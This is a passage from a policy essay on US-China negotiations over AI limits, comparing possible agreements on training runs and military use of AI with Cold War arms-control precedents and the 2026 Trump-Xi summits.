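Each year of restrictions also gives Chinese companies more reason to invest in their own chips, and the pressure from them will weaken as those chips improve. Bessent thought Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". If so, the United States has time to bargain. *Before parity* adds that Beijing would see tighter controls as a breach of the status quo that followed the two leaders' meeting in Busan in October 2025.

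The last option is an agreement that sets no ratio. Daley calls mutual warning a weaker bargain than a cap, because each country could continue development and would only have to disclose its largest training runs. *Before parity* suggests extending the promise of human control over nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. It also proposes a joint commitment to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from non-state groups.

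These measures don't require China to accept second place, but monitoring may still hurt the trailing state more. Daley points out that data on chip use could reveal how quickly a country can bring computing power into service and where its bottlenecks are. China might not want the United States to know which bottlenecks to target. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to resist inspectors in 1964.

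### Shenzhen, November 2026

The measures Trump and Xi have agreed on so far belong in this last category. In September 2026 the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, neither of which limits what the two countries can build. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council announced the same two measures in nearly the same words.

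The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts of that meeting are less consistent. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both men thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day Bessent was more specific, saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

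In China's official record, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to strengthen communication, prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The record does not mention guardrails or a rule for military decisions. Xi's appeal is among his own remarks, not in the passage on what the two sides agreed, which promises an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

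Both governments endorse human control, but only the American accounts describe an agreement to apply it to military use. If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is broader than the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even then, a human who approves a list of targets in a few seconds would count as "involved", and neither government has defined a major military action.

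Either country could easily accept such a rule while behind, and Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". The rule is therefore weak evidence against the parity argument, which concerns limits on capability. It does show that China will make commitments on the use of AI before catching up, much as the Soviet Union accepted the hotline in 1963.

The negotiations are also harder to reconcile with a simple parity rule because in 2026, unlike in 1964, the leading state has often been the more reluctant one. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before the September summit Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added that China agreed. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

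China's calls for cooperation may be sincere, or they may be an easy way to look responsible while the United States refuses. Halpern's 1964 paper offers a third possibility, that a trailing state wants limits to stop the gap from widening. Washington could find out more by offering a specific limit. Until it does, nobody can tell whether Beijing would reject a limit because it would leave China in second place.

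### What Beijing might learn from Moscow

Chinese officials have said they are willing to cooperate on AI, without asking for parity first. In July 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would work with the United States to implement the leaders' consensus on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to use their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

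This differs from China's position on nuclear weapons, where it refuses even to join disarmament talks at this stage. The difference could mean that Beijing is more open to limits on AI, or only that nobody has yet asked it for a major concession.

Chinese leaders also have reason to distrust the Soviet example. American writers tend to treat the 1972 agreements as a success that followed a long wait. A Chinese official could answer that coordination with Washington ended badly for the Soviet Union, which dissolved within months of signing START I. Arms control did not cause the collapse, and the Soviet economy was failing before the treaty. Still, a government whose first concern is to stay in power is unlikely to find the precedent reassuring.

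If China blamed Gorbachev's concessions, it would want a stronger position before negotiating and would look closely at any rule like the one that counted a loaded bomber as one warhead. If it blamed the cost of matching the United States weapon for weapon, it might not pursue parity in AI at all. *Before parity* considers a strategy that fits the second case, in which China would put "good-enough AI" into military equipment and factories and try to stop the United States from turning better models into real advantages.

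If China followed this strategy, it might never match the largest American training runs and might not mind. Washington could then wait indefinitely for parity that Beijing was not seeking. A cap on the size of training runs would do China little harm, because it would mainly restrict American companies. China would find limits on the use of AI in weapons and industry much harder to accept, even though the United States might regard them as the smaller request.
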